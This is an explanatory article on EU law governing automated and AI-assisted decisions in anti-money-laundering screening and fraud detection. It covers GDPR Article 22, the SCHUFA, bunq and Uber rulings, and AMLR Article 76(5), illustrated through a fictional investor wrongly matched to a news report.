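# Human oversight and automated decisions in anti-money-laundering screening and fraud detection under EU law

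## How anti-money-laundering screening and fraud detection reach a decision

Criminals launder money to hide its illegal origin, so that profits from crimes such as drug dealing or fraud can pass for ordinary income. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Money Laundering Risks in the Banking System* (Goldbarsht, 2023) cites a United Nations estimate that money laundering amounts to 2 to 5 per cent of the world's gross domestic product each year. European Union law requires banks, fund managers, brokers, crypto platforms and many other businesses to find out who their customers are, monitor what they do with their money, and tell the authorities when something looks criminal. The law calls these businesses obliged entities. Many of them also use much of the same data for fraud detection, which aims to stop a deception, such as a payment with a stolen card, before the money is gone.

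Software does most of the initial checks. Nonnemann observes in *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing* that a large institution can no longer realistically review every customer or transaction by hand. These checks can lead to a refused application, a frozen payment or a confidential report to the state. Whether EU law allows software to produce such a result alone depends partly on the step at which it arises.

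*Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), or AMLR, will govern those steps from 10 July 2027. It replaces a directive that member states wrote into national law in different ways. Firms already follow broadly the same sequence under those national laws.

Anti-money-laundering screening and fraud detection use older and newer kinds of software side by side. A rule is a condition written by a person, for example "raise an alert if a customer pays in more than a set sum within a week". A machine-learning model finds patterns in past data. It may learn from cases people have already sorted into suspicious and innocent (supervised learning), or it may group similar customers together and pick out those who fit no group (unsupervised learning). A language-model agent is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, that can use tools to search a database, open the documents it finds and write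 up a conclusion. Roussos and Hajduk (2025), in *Harnessing AI for AML/CFT*, date the first statistical methods to the end of the 1990s and the spread of machine learning to about 2004. They describe the Danske Bank scandal of 2018, in which about €200 billion of suspicious transactions had passed through one Estonian branch, as the event that pushed banks towards AI. They also note that EU law does not explicitly require its use.

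### An invented investor

Marta Kovač, a fictional dentist in Ljubljana, applies to invest €50,000 in a fund. The screening software matches her name to a newspaper report about Marta Kovács, a company director in Hungary whom prosecutors are investigating for VAT fraud. The two women are not connected.

Kovač's case involves four parties. She is the investor. The fund manager runs the fund and is responsible for it. The manager pays a separate company, the administrator, to process subscriptions and keep the register of investors. A software vendor licenses the screening tool to the administrator and supplies the database of news reports that the tool uses. Kovač sees only the administrator's web form and has probably never heard of the vendor.

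Under the AMLR, the fund and its manager are both obliged entities, because some funds have no legal personality. The two should divide the work and avoid duplicating it; in this example the manager does it. The administrator acts as the manager's service provider. Some administrators may be obliged entities in their own right, but this example assumes that this one is not. The AMLR treats a service provider as part of the obliged entity for the tasks it performs, and the obliged entity remains fully liable for whatever the provider does or fails to do. The manager must also be able to show its supervisor that it understands the reasoning behind the administrator's work. The vendor is not an obliged entity.

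The tasks that the manager cannot outsource include deciding on the customer's risk profile, deciding whether to accept the customer, and approving the criteria by which software detects suspicious activity. It can outsource reporting to the authorities only to another obliged entity in its own group in the same country. The fund industry has an exception. A fund without legal personality, or one that has only a board of directors and has delegated the processing of subscriptions, may outsource the risk profile, the acceptance decision and the reporting if its supervisor approves beforehand. Kovač's fund has no such approval, so the administrator's software may produce the match and its staff may investigate it, but the manager has to decide whether she becomes an investor.

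### Checking identity and matching names

The process starts with customer due diligence, which means identifying the customer and any people who own or control it, understanding the purpose of the relationship, and keeping that information up to date. A firm must do this whenever it enters a lasting business relationship or carries out a one-off transaction of €10,000 or more, so a €50,000 subscription triggers the duty either way. Kovač must give her full name, place and date of birth, nationality, address, and national identification number if she has one, and prove them with an identity document or a sufficiently secure electronic identity. The firm must generally finish verifying these details before the relationship begins, but a financial institution may open an account earlier if it ensures that no transactions take place until verification is complete.

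Rules handle much of customer identification, such as checking whether a passport has expired and whether its check digits are correct. Machine-learning models compare a selfie with the document photograph and look for signs of forgery. AI agents are more useful when the customer is a company, because finding the person who ultimately owns or controls it requires reading register extracts and shareholder agreements.

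Next the software compares the name with several lists, and a match has very different consequences depending on the list. If the person is under targeted financial sanctions, firms must freeze their assets and may not make funds available to them. The sanctions check also covers companies in which sanctioned people hold more than half the ownership rights, and banks and other financial institutions must repeat it upon every new designation. A politically exposed person holds or has held a prominent public function, such as minister, member of parliament or supreme court judge. This status is not an accusation, but it leads to closer checks because such people have more opportunity to take bribes. The closer checks also cover their family members and close associates.

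The AMLR lists the customer's reputation among the variables that a firm must weigh, and firms learn about it by searching news reports, which the industry calls adverse media. The AMLR sets conditions for using reports about crime. The data must be accurate, come from reliable sources and relate to money laundering, terrorist financing or the offences that generate the laundered money. The firm also needs procedures that distinguish between allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions. The report on Kovács describes an investigation, but a database that files it only under a heading like "financial crime" does not record that.

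Name matching must be approximate, because people misspell names, drop accents and transliterate from other alphabets. A common method is to count the single-letter changes needed to turn one name into the other. Without accents and capitals, the names here are "marta kovac" and "marta kovacs", one letter apart. Dividing that one change by the length of the longer name (12 characters, with the space) and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of about 0.92. If the administrator has set its threshold at 0.85, the software raises an alert. A lower threshold would catch more disguised names but also flag more innocent people.

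Dates of birth settle many of these cases when the list contains them, as sanctions lists often do, but newspapers seldom print them. Without a date of birth, a machine-learning model can weigh weaker clues, such as how common the name is and whether the countries agree. An agent can open the article, find that Kovács is 58 and owns a haulage company, compare that with the application of a 34-year-old dentist, and propose to discard the match. If the article gives only a name and a town, the agent has little more evidence than the letter count provided, although its written explanation may sound just as confident.

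### Scoring the customer and watching the account

The firm then assesses the customer's risk. The AMLR requires an individual analysis and lists factors to consider. Residence in a member state suggests lower risk, while cash-intensive businesses, nominee shareholders and payments from unknown third parties suggest higher risk. The simplest risk score is a sum of points with cut-offs for low, medium and high. A machine-learning version takes its weights from past cases, which can make it more accurate but makes it harder to explain why one customer scored higher than another. An agent can assemble the profile used for scoring, for instance by summarising what a customer's documents show about the source of the money.

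The score determines how much the firm asks of the customer and how often it asks again, which is at least once a year for higher-risk customers and at least every five years for everyone else. An error at the matching step can affect the score. If nobody resolves the news match, it counts against Kovač's reputation and raises her score, even though she has done nothing to cause this.

Monitoring begins once she is an investor. AMLA (2026), the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority, describes it as keeping customer information up to date and watching transactions. The legal test is whether the transactions fit what the firm knows about the customer, her occupation and her risk profile. In a fund, a typical rule would raise an alert when an investor sells her units within weeks of buying them, or asks for the proceeds to be sent to an account in another person's name. AMLA consulted on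 draft monitoring guidelines until 3 September 2026, and according to A&O Shearman's *AMLA consults on draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring of business relationships* (2026), the draft allows both manual and automated controls.

Goldbarsht describes rule-based monitoring as a decision tree that sends outliers to a person, and criticises it because launderers can work out the thresholds and stay beneath them, and because most alerts concern innocent customers. Machine learning can improve on this. When United Overseas Bank in Singapore piloted models on top of its existing rules, false positives in transaction monitoring fell by 40 per cent and true positives rose by 5 per cent, though these are early figures from one bank. Better models do not remove a more basic limit. Roussos and Hajduk point out that these systems identify abnormal patterns, which are not in themselves crimes. For example,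 a dentist's transactions may look abnormal because she has sold her practice and invested the proceeds.

### From alert to outcome

An alert is only a signal that a person or system should look further. Alerts join a queue, and in rule-based systems the vast majority are false positives (above 98 per cent, by an estimate Goldbarsht repeats). Traditionally, a junior analyst opens each alert, compares it with the customer file, and either closes it with a short note or passes it to a more senior colleague, who may ask the customer for documents. Rules can sort the queue by type, and machine-learning scores can put the most likely cases first. An AI agent can also collect the file, draft the note and recommend an outcome. In some systems, software closes the alert as well.

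The AMLR requires the firm to assess a doubtful transaction against any relevant fact it knows, so the firm cannot rely on the alert alone. It must keep a record of the assessment and its result even when it decides there is nothing to report.

Several outcomes are possible, and more than one may follow from the same case:

- The firm approves the customer or lets the transaction through.
- It restricts what the customer can do. In particular, it must hold back a transaction that it knows or suspects to be linked to crime until it has reported it. If the authorities give no instruction to the contrary within three working days, the firm may weigh the risk and go ahead.
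- It refuses the application, or closes the account of an existing customer. This is compulsory where the firm cannot complete its due diligence, and the firm must then also consider making a report. Firms also turn people away because they judge the risk too high.
- It sends a suspicious transaction report to the financial intelligence unit, the national body that analyses such reports. The duty covers attempted transactions, and the firm's compliance officer transmits the report.

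The firm must not tell the customer that it has made a report or is analysing a suspicion. Doing so is known as tipping off. A customer may therefore have a normal account while the state holds a report on them, or be refused when no report has been made. For Kovač the best outcome is that an analyst reads the article and closes the alert in a few minutes. A less careful analyst might leave the match open and let her subscription stall, or recommend that the manager decline her. By declining her, the manager would lose one small investor and avoid an argument with its supervisor.

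### How fraud detection differs

Suppose Kovač does become an investor, and a thief later obtains her password and orders the fund to pay out her €50,000. Fraud detection exists for cases like this, where the customer is a potential victim, along with whichever firm has to refund her. In anti-money-laundering work, the customer is the potential offender and someone else is the victim, often of a crime committed long before.

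Fraud detection has to work faster than most anti-money-laundering screening. A fraud system must score a card payment or an instant transfer before the money leaves, because recovering it afterwards is difficult. Software therefore commonly blocks suspicious payments before a person reviews them. Most anti-money-laundering alerts can wait for days, but sanctions checks cannot, because a firm breaks the law as soon as it pays a sanctioned person.

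Fraud teams also learn more from their mistakes. Victims complain, and customers whose genuine payments fail complain even sooner, which steadily provides confirmed cases for training fraud models. A firm that reports suspected laundering may never hear whether it was right, so anti-money-laundering models are often trained on analysts' past decisions instead and reproduce the analysts' habits as well as their judgement. A fraud team can also ring Kovač to ask whether she gave the order, while a money-laundering investigator is less free to do so because of the ban on tipping off.

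In practice the two overlap, since stolen money has to be laundered and the account that receives it may trigger alerts in both systems. Roussos and Hajduk regard fraud prevention as a natural companion to anti-money-laundering work. The firm must still keep track of which purpose it is serving, because the AMLR allows it to use personal data collected under that regulation only to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing, and prohibits further use incompatible with that purpose.

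### Three laws and their dates

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data and restricts decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement when they seriously affect a person. The AMLR requires firms to carry out the checks described above and sets conditions for automating the resulting decisions. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets common rules for AI systems, with the strictest requirements for uses it lists as high-risk. Whether screening and fraud systems are among those uses is a separate question.

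| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2018 | The GDPR |
| 10 July 2027 | The AMLR, for nearly all obliged entities |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties for the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III |

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The law firm Garrigues reported that the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another delay, because the new date is fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready. A listed system already on the market by the new date comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Changes to the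 GDPR are also under discussion, but SCL, a British society for technology law, reported only that the Council had agreed a negotiating position and that talks on a final text were still to come.

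## When the GDPR treats a screening result as an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to have software alone make decisions that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. It expressly covers decisions based on profiling, which means using software to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or behaviour. A money-laundering risk score is therefore a form of profiling. Article 22 protects only natural persons, so a company that applies to invest cannot rely on it, although its owners and directors may be able to if the software assesses them as individuals.

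The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle, even though it is worded as a right. Noguera reprints and explains the judgment in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*. A firm can break Article 22 even if the customer never complains, so it has to work out in advance which of its screening results fall under it.

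### A decision, solely automated, with a serious effect

The prohibition in Article 22 applies only where there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and its effect on the person is serious enough. If any of these elements is missing, Article 22 does not apply, but the rest of the GDPR still governs the data.

The GDPR does not define "decision", but the Court gave the word a broad meaning, relying partly on recital 71, the part of the preamble that explains Article 22. Under that recital, a decision "may include a measure", so a firm can make a decision without sending a formal refusal. If the administrator's software leaves Marta Kovač's subscription on hold because of an unresolved news match, the hold itself could be a decision.

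Whether a decision is "solely" automated depends on what people contribute to the outcome. If the software refuses Kovač and sends her the email, the decision is solely automated because no person contributed to it. Most disputes concern the less obvious case where an employee looks at the software's result and adopts it.

The main guidance on legal and similarly significant effects comes from the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board. Its guidelines on automated decision-making, adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, give the cancellation of a contract as an example of a legal effect, which would cover closing an existing investor's account. An effect is similarly significant if it seriously alters a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, especially if it lasts or excludes the person from something.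 Recital 71 of the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

A request for one more document will usually fall below this threshold. It is less clear whether refusing Kovač's subscription meets it. She can invest her €50,000 elsewhere, so she loses less than someone whose only bank account is closed. But a person refused credit online can often apply to another lender too, and the recital still includes that refusal. A manager would therefore be unwise to assume that refusing an investor falls below the threshold.

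### The three exceptions

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision in three situations. The first is when the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller, meaning the organisation that determines why and how personal data are used. Under the guidelines, "necessary" has a strict meaning, so the controller cannot rely on this exception if effective but less intrusive means would achieve the same goal. The guidelines also allow for cases where a very large volume makes routine human review impractical. A payment company that scores instant transfers within seconds therefore has a better argument than a fund manager with a few dozen applications a week. The manager also screens Kovač mainly because anti-money-laundering law requires it, so the contract is an awkward justification.

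EU law, or the law of a member state to which the controller is subject, may also authorise the decision if it lays down suitable measures to protect the person. The AMLR contains such a provision, with its own conditions. A general duty to monitor customers may not be enough. In the SCHUFA case, the German court that referred the question to the Court of Justice doubted whether a German statute on credit scoring provided the necessary authority, because it regulated the use of a score but not its creation. A firm that relies on this exception should check that the law authorises the particular decision its software makes.

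The last possibility is the person's explicit consent, which is rarely suitable for anti-money-laundering checks. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, and the person can withdraw it at any time. Kovač cannot invest without being screened, so she would have little freedom to refuse, and a money launderer would have a strong reason to withdraw consent.

A firm that relies on contract or consent must give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. Article 22 does not list these rights for decisions authorised by law, but the Court held in SCHUFA that the authorising law must include them. That law must also require sound statistical methods and measures to reduce errors, correct inaccurate data and prevent discrimination. A member state cannot use it to set aside the GDPR's general principles or the GDPR's requirement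 of a lawful basis for using the data.

Where Article 22 applies, the firm must also tell people that it uses automated decision-making and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court examined this duty more closely in 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, which include data revealing political opinions or religious beliefs and biometric data used to identify someone. A solely automated decision may be based on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both cases require suitable safeguards. These limits matter from the start of onboarding, because software that compares a selfie with a passport photograph uses biometric data. They may matter again when a news search reveals that a customer belongs to a political party. The GDPR regulates data about criminal convictions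 separately.

### What recital 71 allows for fraud monitoring

Recital 71 describes automated decision-making as permissible where EU or national law expressly authorises it, "including for fraud and tax-evasion monitoring and prevention purposes". Such monitoring must follow the rules, standards and recommendations of EU institutions or national oversight bodies. The recital also mentions the purpose of ensuring the security and reliability of a service the controller provides.

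The passage illustrates the exception for decisions authorised by law and does not exempt fraud detection in general. A bank still has to identify the law that authorises its decision, and its own fraud policy is not a law. A recital can help to interpret the articles of a regulation but cannot create an exception that they do not contain. The passage does not mention money laundering, which a court might well regard as comparable to fraud and tax evasion, but the express authorisation would have to come from elsewhere, such as the AMLR.

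### SCHUFA: when a score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that gives its business customers information about people's creditworthiness. It calculates a score that predicts, for example, how likely someone is to repay a loan, based on how a group of people with similar characteristics behaved in the past.

A lender received negative information from SCHUFA about a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, and then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it would not disclose the factors it had used or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

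OQ complained to Hesse's data protection authority in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision, even though someone else decided whether to grant the loan.

The Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation about a person. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. In assessing the score's effect on the applicant, the Court relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases, and concluded that the score played a determining role.

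The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation of the scoring from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. She could ask the bank, but the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Treating the score as a decision places the GDPR's duties for automated decisions on SCHUFA, which can explain the score.

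According to Noguera, a bank employee took the final decision to refuse the loan, a detail that is not in the judgment. Before the judgment, companies had generally understood that a human step at the end of the process kept them outside Article 22. The Court asked how much weight the bank gave to the score, not how carefully anyone there had considered OQ's application. A final human decision is therefore not enough on its own to keep the process outside Article 22, at least where one organisation produces the score and another relies on it.

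Producing such a score is prohibited unless an exception applies. The Court left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the German statute provided one, so the ruling did not declare SCHUFA's business unlawful.

### Scores from vendors and administrators

The judgment itself concerns credit agencies and people's ability to pay, but its reasoning extends further. Noguera expects it to affect health care, insurance, housing and employment. It seems to extend just as naturally to anti-money-laundering scores, because they also evaluate a person and pass from one company to another. How the judgment would apply to Kovač depends on who controls the data.

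Suppose first that the vendor keeps its own database of people in the news, gives each a risk rating, and sells the ratings to hundreds of financial firms. Its position is close to SCHUFA's. If fund managers reject almost everyone rated high risk, the rating may itself be an automated decision, and the vendor would need an exception under Article 22. The vendor could not avoid this requirement by stating in its contract that customers make their own decisions, since SCHUFA made the same argument and lost.

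The vendor may instead only license the software, which the administrator runs on the manager's behalf. An administrator that handles investor data solely on the manager's instructions is a processor, not a controller, and a vendor that never handles the data is neither. The score is then legally the manager's own, whereas in SCHUFA one controller sent a score to another. The manager therefore cannot describe the score as another company's decision, and has to ask whether its own refusal of Kovač was solely automated.

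Many contracts fall between these two arrangements. For example, an administrator that reuses its findings about Kovač to screen her for other funds may become a controller for that use. Fund managers therefore need to know who produces each score, for what purpose, and how often the score determines the outcome.

### The bunq ruling

Nine months after SCHUFA, a Dutch court considered a transaction-monitoring alert at bunq, a Dutch online bank. A&O Shearman's *The Dutch Hague Court upholds Bunq's decision in GDPR data access case* describes the court's reasoning in detail. In November 2023, bunq's monitoring system flagged a customer's payment. The bank asked him for documents to verify the source of his income, and on 24 November it blocked his accounts.

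According to A&O Shearman, bunq imposed the block before the customer's deadline had passed, but Vixio's *Dutch Court Dismisses GDPR Request, Emphasising Precedence Of AML Laws* (2024) reports that he had failed to supply the documents in time. The bank lifted the block on the day he provided them.

The customer then used his right of access under the GDPR to find out what had happened. The bank gave him various data and told him a flagged payment had prompted the investigation. He wanted more, including the reasons for the investigation and an explanation of the system's logic, because he assumed software had made the decision. The bank replied that it had not used automated decision-making. It also argued that disclosing how the system worked would help criminals avoid it and would reveal trade secrets.

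The Hague District Court ruled for bunq on 9 September 2024. It found that the bank had already provided the personal data it had to disclose, including the customer's risk score, the number of payments and the public online sources the bank had consulted.

The court reasoned that the algorithm had flagged the payment without human involvement, but that any further action required a human decision. According to bunq, its employees decided to act on the alert and carried out the investigation. The court concluded that the process was not automated decision-making under Article 22, so bunq did not have to disclose the logic of its monitoring system.

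The court also considered whether the customer could obtain more information about the cause of the investigation even without an automated decision, and held that he could not. Dutch law allows a firm to restrict the right of access to prevent crime, and the court gave crime prevention more weight than the customer's interest in knowing why bunq had investigated him. It noted that he had some explanation, since he knew that a payment was the cause and could see all his payments. He had to pay the bank's legal costs of €2,062.

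The law firm A&O Shearman argues that the result could be similar elsewhere in the EU without the Dutch provision, because the GDPR itself protects the rights of others, including trade secrets, when a person asks for a copy of their data. This argument is not part of the ruling.

### When staff almost always follow the flag

The bunq court's distinction between an alert and the action that follows is convincing when the alert actually leaves the outcome open. The estimate cited earlier, that more than 98 per cent of alerts in rule-based systems are false positives, supports the distinction. If a system raises 1,000 alerts and analysts close 980 of them, the alert cannot determine the outcome, because the analysts separate the remaining 20 customers from the others.

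This changes if the firm adds a model that ranks the alerts. Suppose the model marks 20 of the 1,000 as critical, and analysts block the account in 19 of those 20 cases. The original alert still has very little effect on whether an account is blocked, but the "critical" label predicts a block about as reliably as a poor SCHUFA score predicted the refusal of a loan. A firm that reported only how many of the 1,000 alerts its analysts closed would conceal this.

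The first of two objections to applying SCHUFA here is that bunq ran its own monitoring system, whereas the Court of Justice was dealing with a score that passed between companies. The customer of a single bank can direct every question to that bank, so the gap in legal protection that worried the Court does not arise. This is a good reason not to treat every internal score as a separate decision, but it does not apply to the bank's final decision. If the employee's approval is a formality, the block is the bank's own solely automated decision, and the flag need not be treated as a decision.

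A high rate of agreement between analysts and a model does not prove that the analysts' review is empty, because careful analysts will often agree with an excellent model. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice set no percentage above which a firm "draws strongly" on a score. It is also unclear whether a firm can draw strongly on a score and still take a meaningful human decision. The Court's reasoning suggests that a score from another company could count as a decision even then. Where a firm produces the score itself, it seems fairer to look at what its analysts actually did. Near-total agreement should still prompt closer examination, particularly as firms replace crude rules with more accurate models and lose the evidence of independence that analysts used to provide by closing thousands of alerts.

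The bunq ruling is therefore a sound precedent for an alert that starts an investigation, but a weak one for a block that staff impose almost every time the system recommends it. A&O Shearman reports that the court accepted the bank's explanation that employees had made the decisions, but mentions no evidence of how often those employees disagreed with the system. If a later court found that a similar block was in substance automated, the customer would have a stronger right to an explanation, and the court would have to weigh that right again against the bank's interest in preventing crime.

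### What makes human involvement more than symbolic

Under the Working Party's guidelines, a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", for instance by having an employee routinely apply automated profiles without any real influence on the result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The firm should also record the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it occurs, in its data protection impact assessment, the written analysis that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing.

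In Kovač's case, this rules out a screen that shows the analyst only a score of 92 and a "confirm" button. The analyst needs to see the newspaper article and the application, know enough to notice that a 34-year-old dentist is not the company director in the article, and be able to discard the match. A junior employee who can approve the software's recommendation, but must write a justification and find a manager before rejecting it, has much less authority in practice than they have formally.

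The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar standards on 4 April 2023 in cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers in the United Kingdom and Portugal for alleged fraud. It argued that its software only detected suspicious patterns and that a specialist team then reviewed each case. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the Court of Appeal rejected it because Uber had not shown that the team's intervention was much more than a symbolic act. The court also considered that Uber had not heard the drivers before dismissing them. It treated the deactivations as solely automated decisions, which entitled the drivers to an explanation.

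The Ola ruling is relevant to risk scoring. Ola assigned drivers a "fraud probability score" and an earnings profile, and the court ordered the company to explain how it used both in automated decisions, including the allocation of rides.

The Uber case closely resembles the bunq case, since both companies claimed that software had raised a suspicion and employees had decided how to respond. They were treated differently mainly because the Amsterdam court expected proof of what the employees had contributed. That is the better approach, because the customer cannot see what happens inside the company. A firm that wants to rely on human involvement should expect to show who reviewed the case, what they looked at and why they reached their conclusion. However, the Amsterdam rulings do not bind courts in other member states and predate SCHUFA.

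Part of the Uber ruling is hard to apply to anti-money-laundering work. Uber could have told its drivers what it suspected and asked for their response. A fund manager can ask Kovač whether she has ever run a company in Hungary, but once it is analysing a suspicion, it must not tip her off. Its analysts may therefore have to decide fairly after hearing from a customer who does not know what they suspect.

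### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The proposed text would replace the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a statement that such a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only in the three situations where Article 22 already allows this.

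The more important change would let a firm rely on the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". At present, the fact that an employee could assess Kovač's application just as well is a strong argument that automation is not necessary. The proposal would largely remove that argument, although she could still ask for human intervention afterwards and contest the result. The AMLR's own conditions would still apply.

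The proposal met resistance in the Council of the EU, where member state governments negotiate. The Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (20 February 2026) removed the change. The German news site netzpolitik.org reported the deletion in *Datenschutz-Reform*, and EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed it in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

The removal lasted about two months. The Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026), dated 17 April, presented a new version of Article 22 that several governments had requested. This version kept the structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions and the idea of an individual right. However, the accompanying recital retained the Commission's main point that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if software is not the only way to make it.

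The Council of the EU's draft negotiating position of 22 June, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), again expressed Article 22 as a right with three exceptions. It kept the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, and repeated the clarification about contracts in the recital. The draft would preserve more of the present wording than the Commission's proposal, while still making the contract exception easier to use.

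The Council agreed its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but how that text words Article 22 is unconfirmed. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the summary by the Society for Computers & Law and The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* all describe the agreement without mentioning the article. The June version may not have survived, since the text changed in other respects. In April, for example, the Council presidency had suggested dropping a separate article on using personal data to develop AI, yet The Paypers reports that the October text contains one. Firms planning for the reform can check the wording in the mandate itself, which the Council published the following day.

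Parliament had not adopted its position when the Council reached agreement. A joint draft report from Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees appeared in June, and MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes it as largely preserving the GDPR's safeguards on automated decision-making. Parliament can still change the draft. Negotiations on the final law can begin only after Parliament has adopted its mandate, and the present Article 22 applies until a new law takes effect.

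## Decisions that the EU anti-money-laundering regulation reserves for human intervention

From 10 July 2027, obliged entities will have to apply another test alongside Article 22 of the GDPR. Whether Article 22 applies depends on how seriously a decision affects a person. The AMLR requires human involvement, however small the effect, in every decision listed in paragraph 5 of the European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024).

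Paragraph 5 begins with a permission. Firms "may adopt decisions resulting from automated processes", including profiling, or from processes that involve AI systems, on these conditions:

- The systems process only data that the firm obtained under Chapter III of the AMLR, which deals with customer due diligence.
- Decisions on the list are subject to "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision". The list covers entering into, refusing or maintaining a business relationship, carrying out or refusing an occasional transaction, and increasing or decreasing the extent of due diligence.
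- The customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicious transaction report.

An occasional transaction takes place outside a lasting relationship, as when a tourist changes money at a bureau de change.

The paragraph also covers fixed rules, because they are automated processes too, so a firm cannot avoid the conditions by replacing an AI model with a table of points. Nor does the paragraph contain the word "solely", which causes most disputes under Article 22. Suppose an analyst reads a summary written by an AI agent, checks it carefully and refuses Marta Kovač. Article 22 would not normally apply, because a person made the decision. But the refusal still results from a process involving an AI system, so the data limit and the right to an explanation apply.

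### How the list differs from the GDPR test

A request for one more document will usually be too minor to fall under Article 22. Under the AMLR, whether a person must be involved depends on the reason for the request. If Kovač's passport scan is blurred, asking for a better one completes a check that the firm was already carrying out. If software generates a request for proof of where her wealth came from because her risk score has risen, that request increases the extent of due diligence, so a person must be involved.

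The list also includes decisions that favour the customer, such as accepting her or reducing the checks on her. The GDPR protects individuals from unfair treatment, but the AMLR also has to keep criminals out. Launderers will not complain when the software wrongly reduces the checks on them, so the person who intervenes has to look for suspicious customers the software missed as well as innocent ones it flagged.

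Under the GDPR, a firm can sometimes justify a solely automated decision on the basis of a contract or the customer's explicit consent. The AMLR's list has no such exceptions, so Kovač could not waive the human intervention even if she wanted a faster answer.

Another difference is that Article 22 protects only natural persons, while Article 76(5) refers to a "customer", which may be a company. Article 76 deals with personal data, but in practice that is little reason to treat companies as outside its scope, because screening a company involves checking its directors and owners.

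Nonnemann explains that the AMLR supplements the GDPR and does not create a separate data protection regime. A firm must therefore check a decision against both the AMLR's list and Article 22 of the GDPR, and the results can differ. A request for proof of wealth is on the list but probably outside Article 22, while a month-long block on someone's only bank account may fall under Article 22 without being on the list.

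### Which decisions are on the list

The last column of this table continues Kovač's example, including the later theft of her password.

| Decision | On the list? | Other rules that govern it | In Kovač's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a customer | Yes | The firm must carry out due diligence | The manager admits her to the fund |
| Refusing a customer or ending a relationship | Yes | Compulsory if the firm cannot complete due diligence; GDPR Article 22 if software decides alone and the effect is serious | The manager declines her because of the news match |
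| Maintaining a relationship | Yes | The firm must update its information at least every year or every five years, depending on risk | The manager reviews her file and keeps her as an investor |
| Carrying out or refusing an occasional transaction | Yes | Due diligence from €10,000, and below that in some cases | Does not arise, because she is entering a lasting relationship |
| Raising or lowering due diligence | Yes | The firm must analyse each customer's risk individually | The manager asks for proof of her wealth |
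| Raising an alert | No | The firm must monitor customers and approve the detection criteria itself | Software matches her name to that of Marta Kovács |
| Closing an alert | No | The firm must assess possible suspicions against all relevant facts and record the result | An agent or analyst discards the match |
| Holding one payment within an existing relationship | No | The firm must hold a transaction it suspects until it has reported it; GDPR Article 22 if software decides alone and the effect is serious | The fund delays the €50,000 payout that the thief ordered |
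| Reporting suspicion | No | The compliance officer is responsible for the report; the firm must not tip off the customer | The compliance officer reports the attempted theft |

The wording on maintaining a relationship is ambiguous. A decision "to enter or refuse to enter into or maintain a business relationship" could include only a refusal to maintain the relationship, or also a decision to continue it. The difference is considerable for a large bank. A bank that has two million low-risk customers and reviews each of them every five years completes 400,000 reviews a year, most of which change nothing.

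The rest of the list supports the broader reading, because it pairs carrying out a transaction with refusing it, and increasing due diligence with decreasing it. However, some updates, such as an automatic change of address, involve no decision about whether to keep the customer. If the review turns up a criminal investigation and the bank keeps the customer anyway, that is a decision to maintain the relationship, even if it was automated, and it requires human intervention.

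Decisions not on the list must still meet the data limit and other rules, and all except reporting decisions carry the right to an explanation and a challenge. The AMLR regulates the criteria for alerts more than individual alerts, because raising an alert has little effect in itself. Closing one can have a large effect, since it may end the only inquiry into a launderer, and AMLA's draft monitoring guidelines cover that step in more detail.

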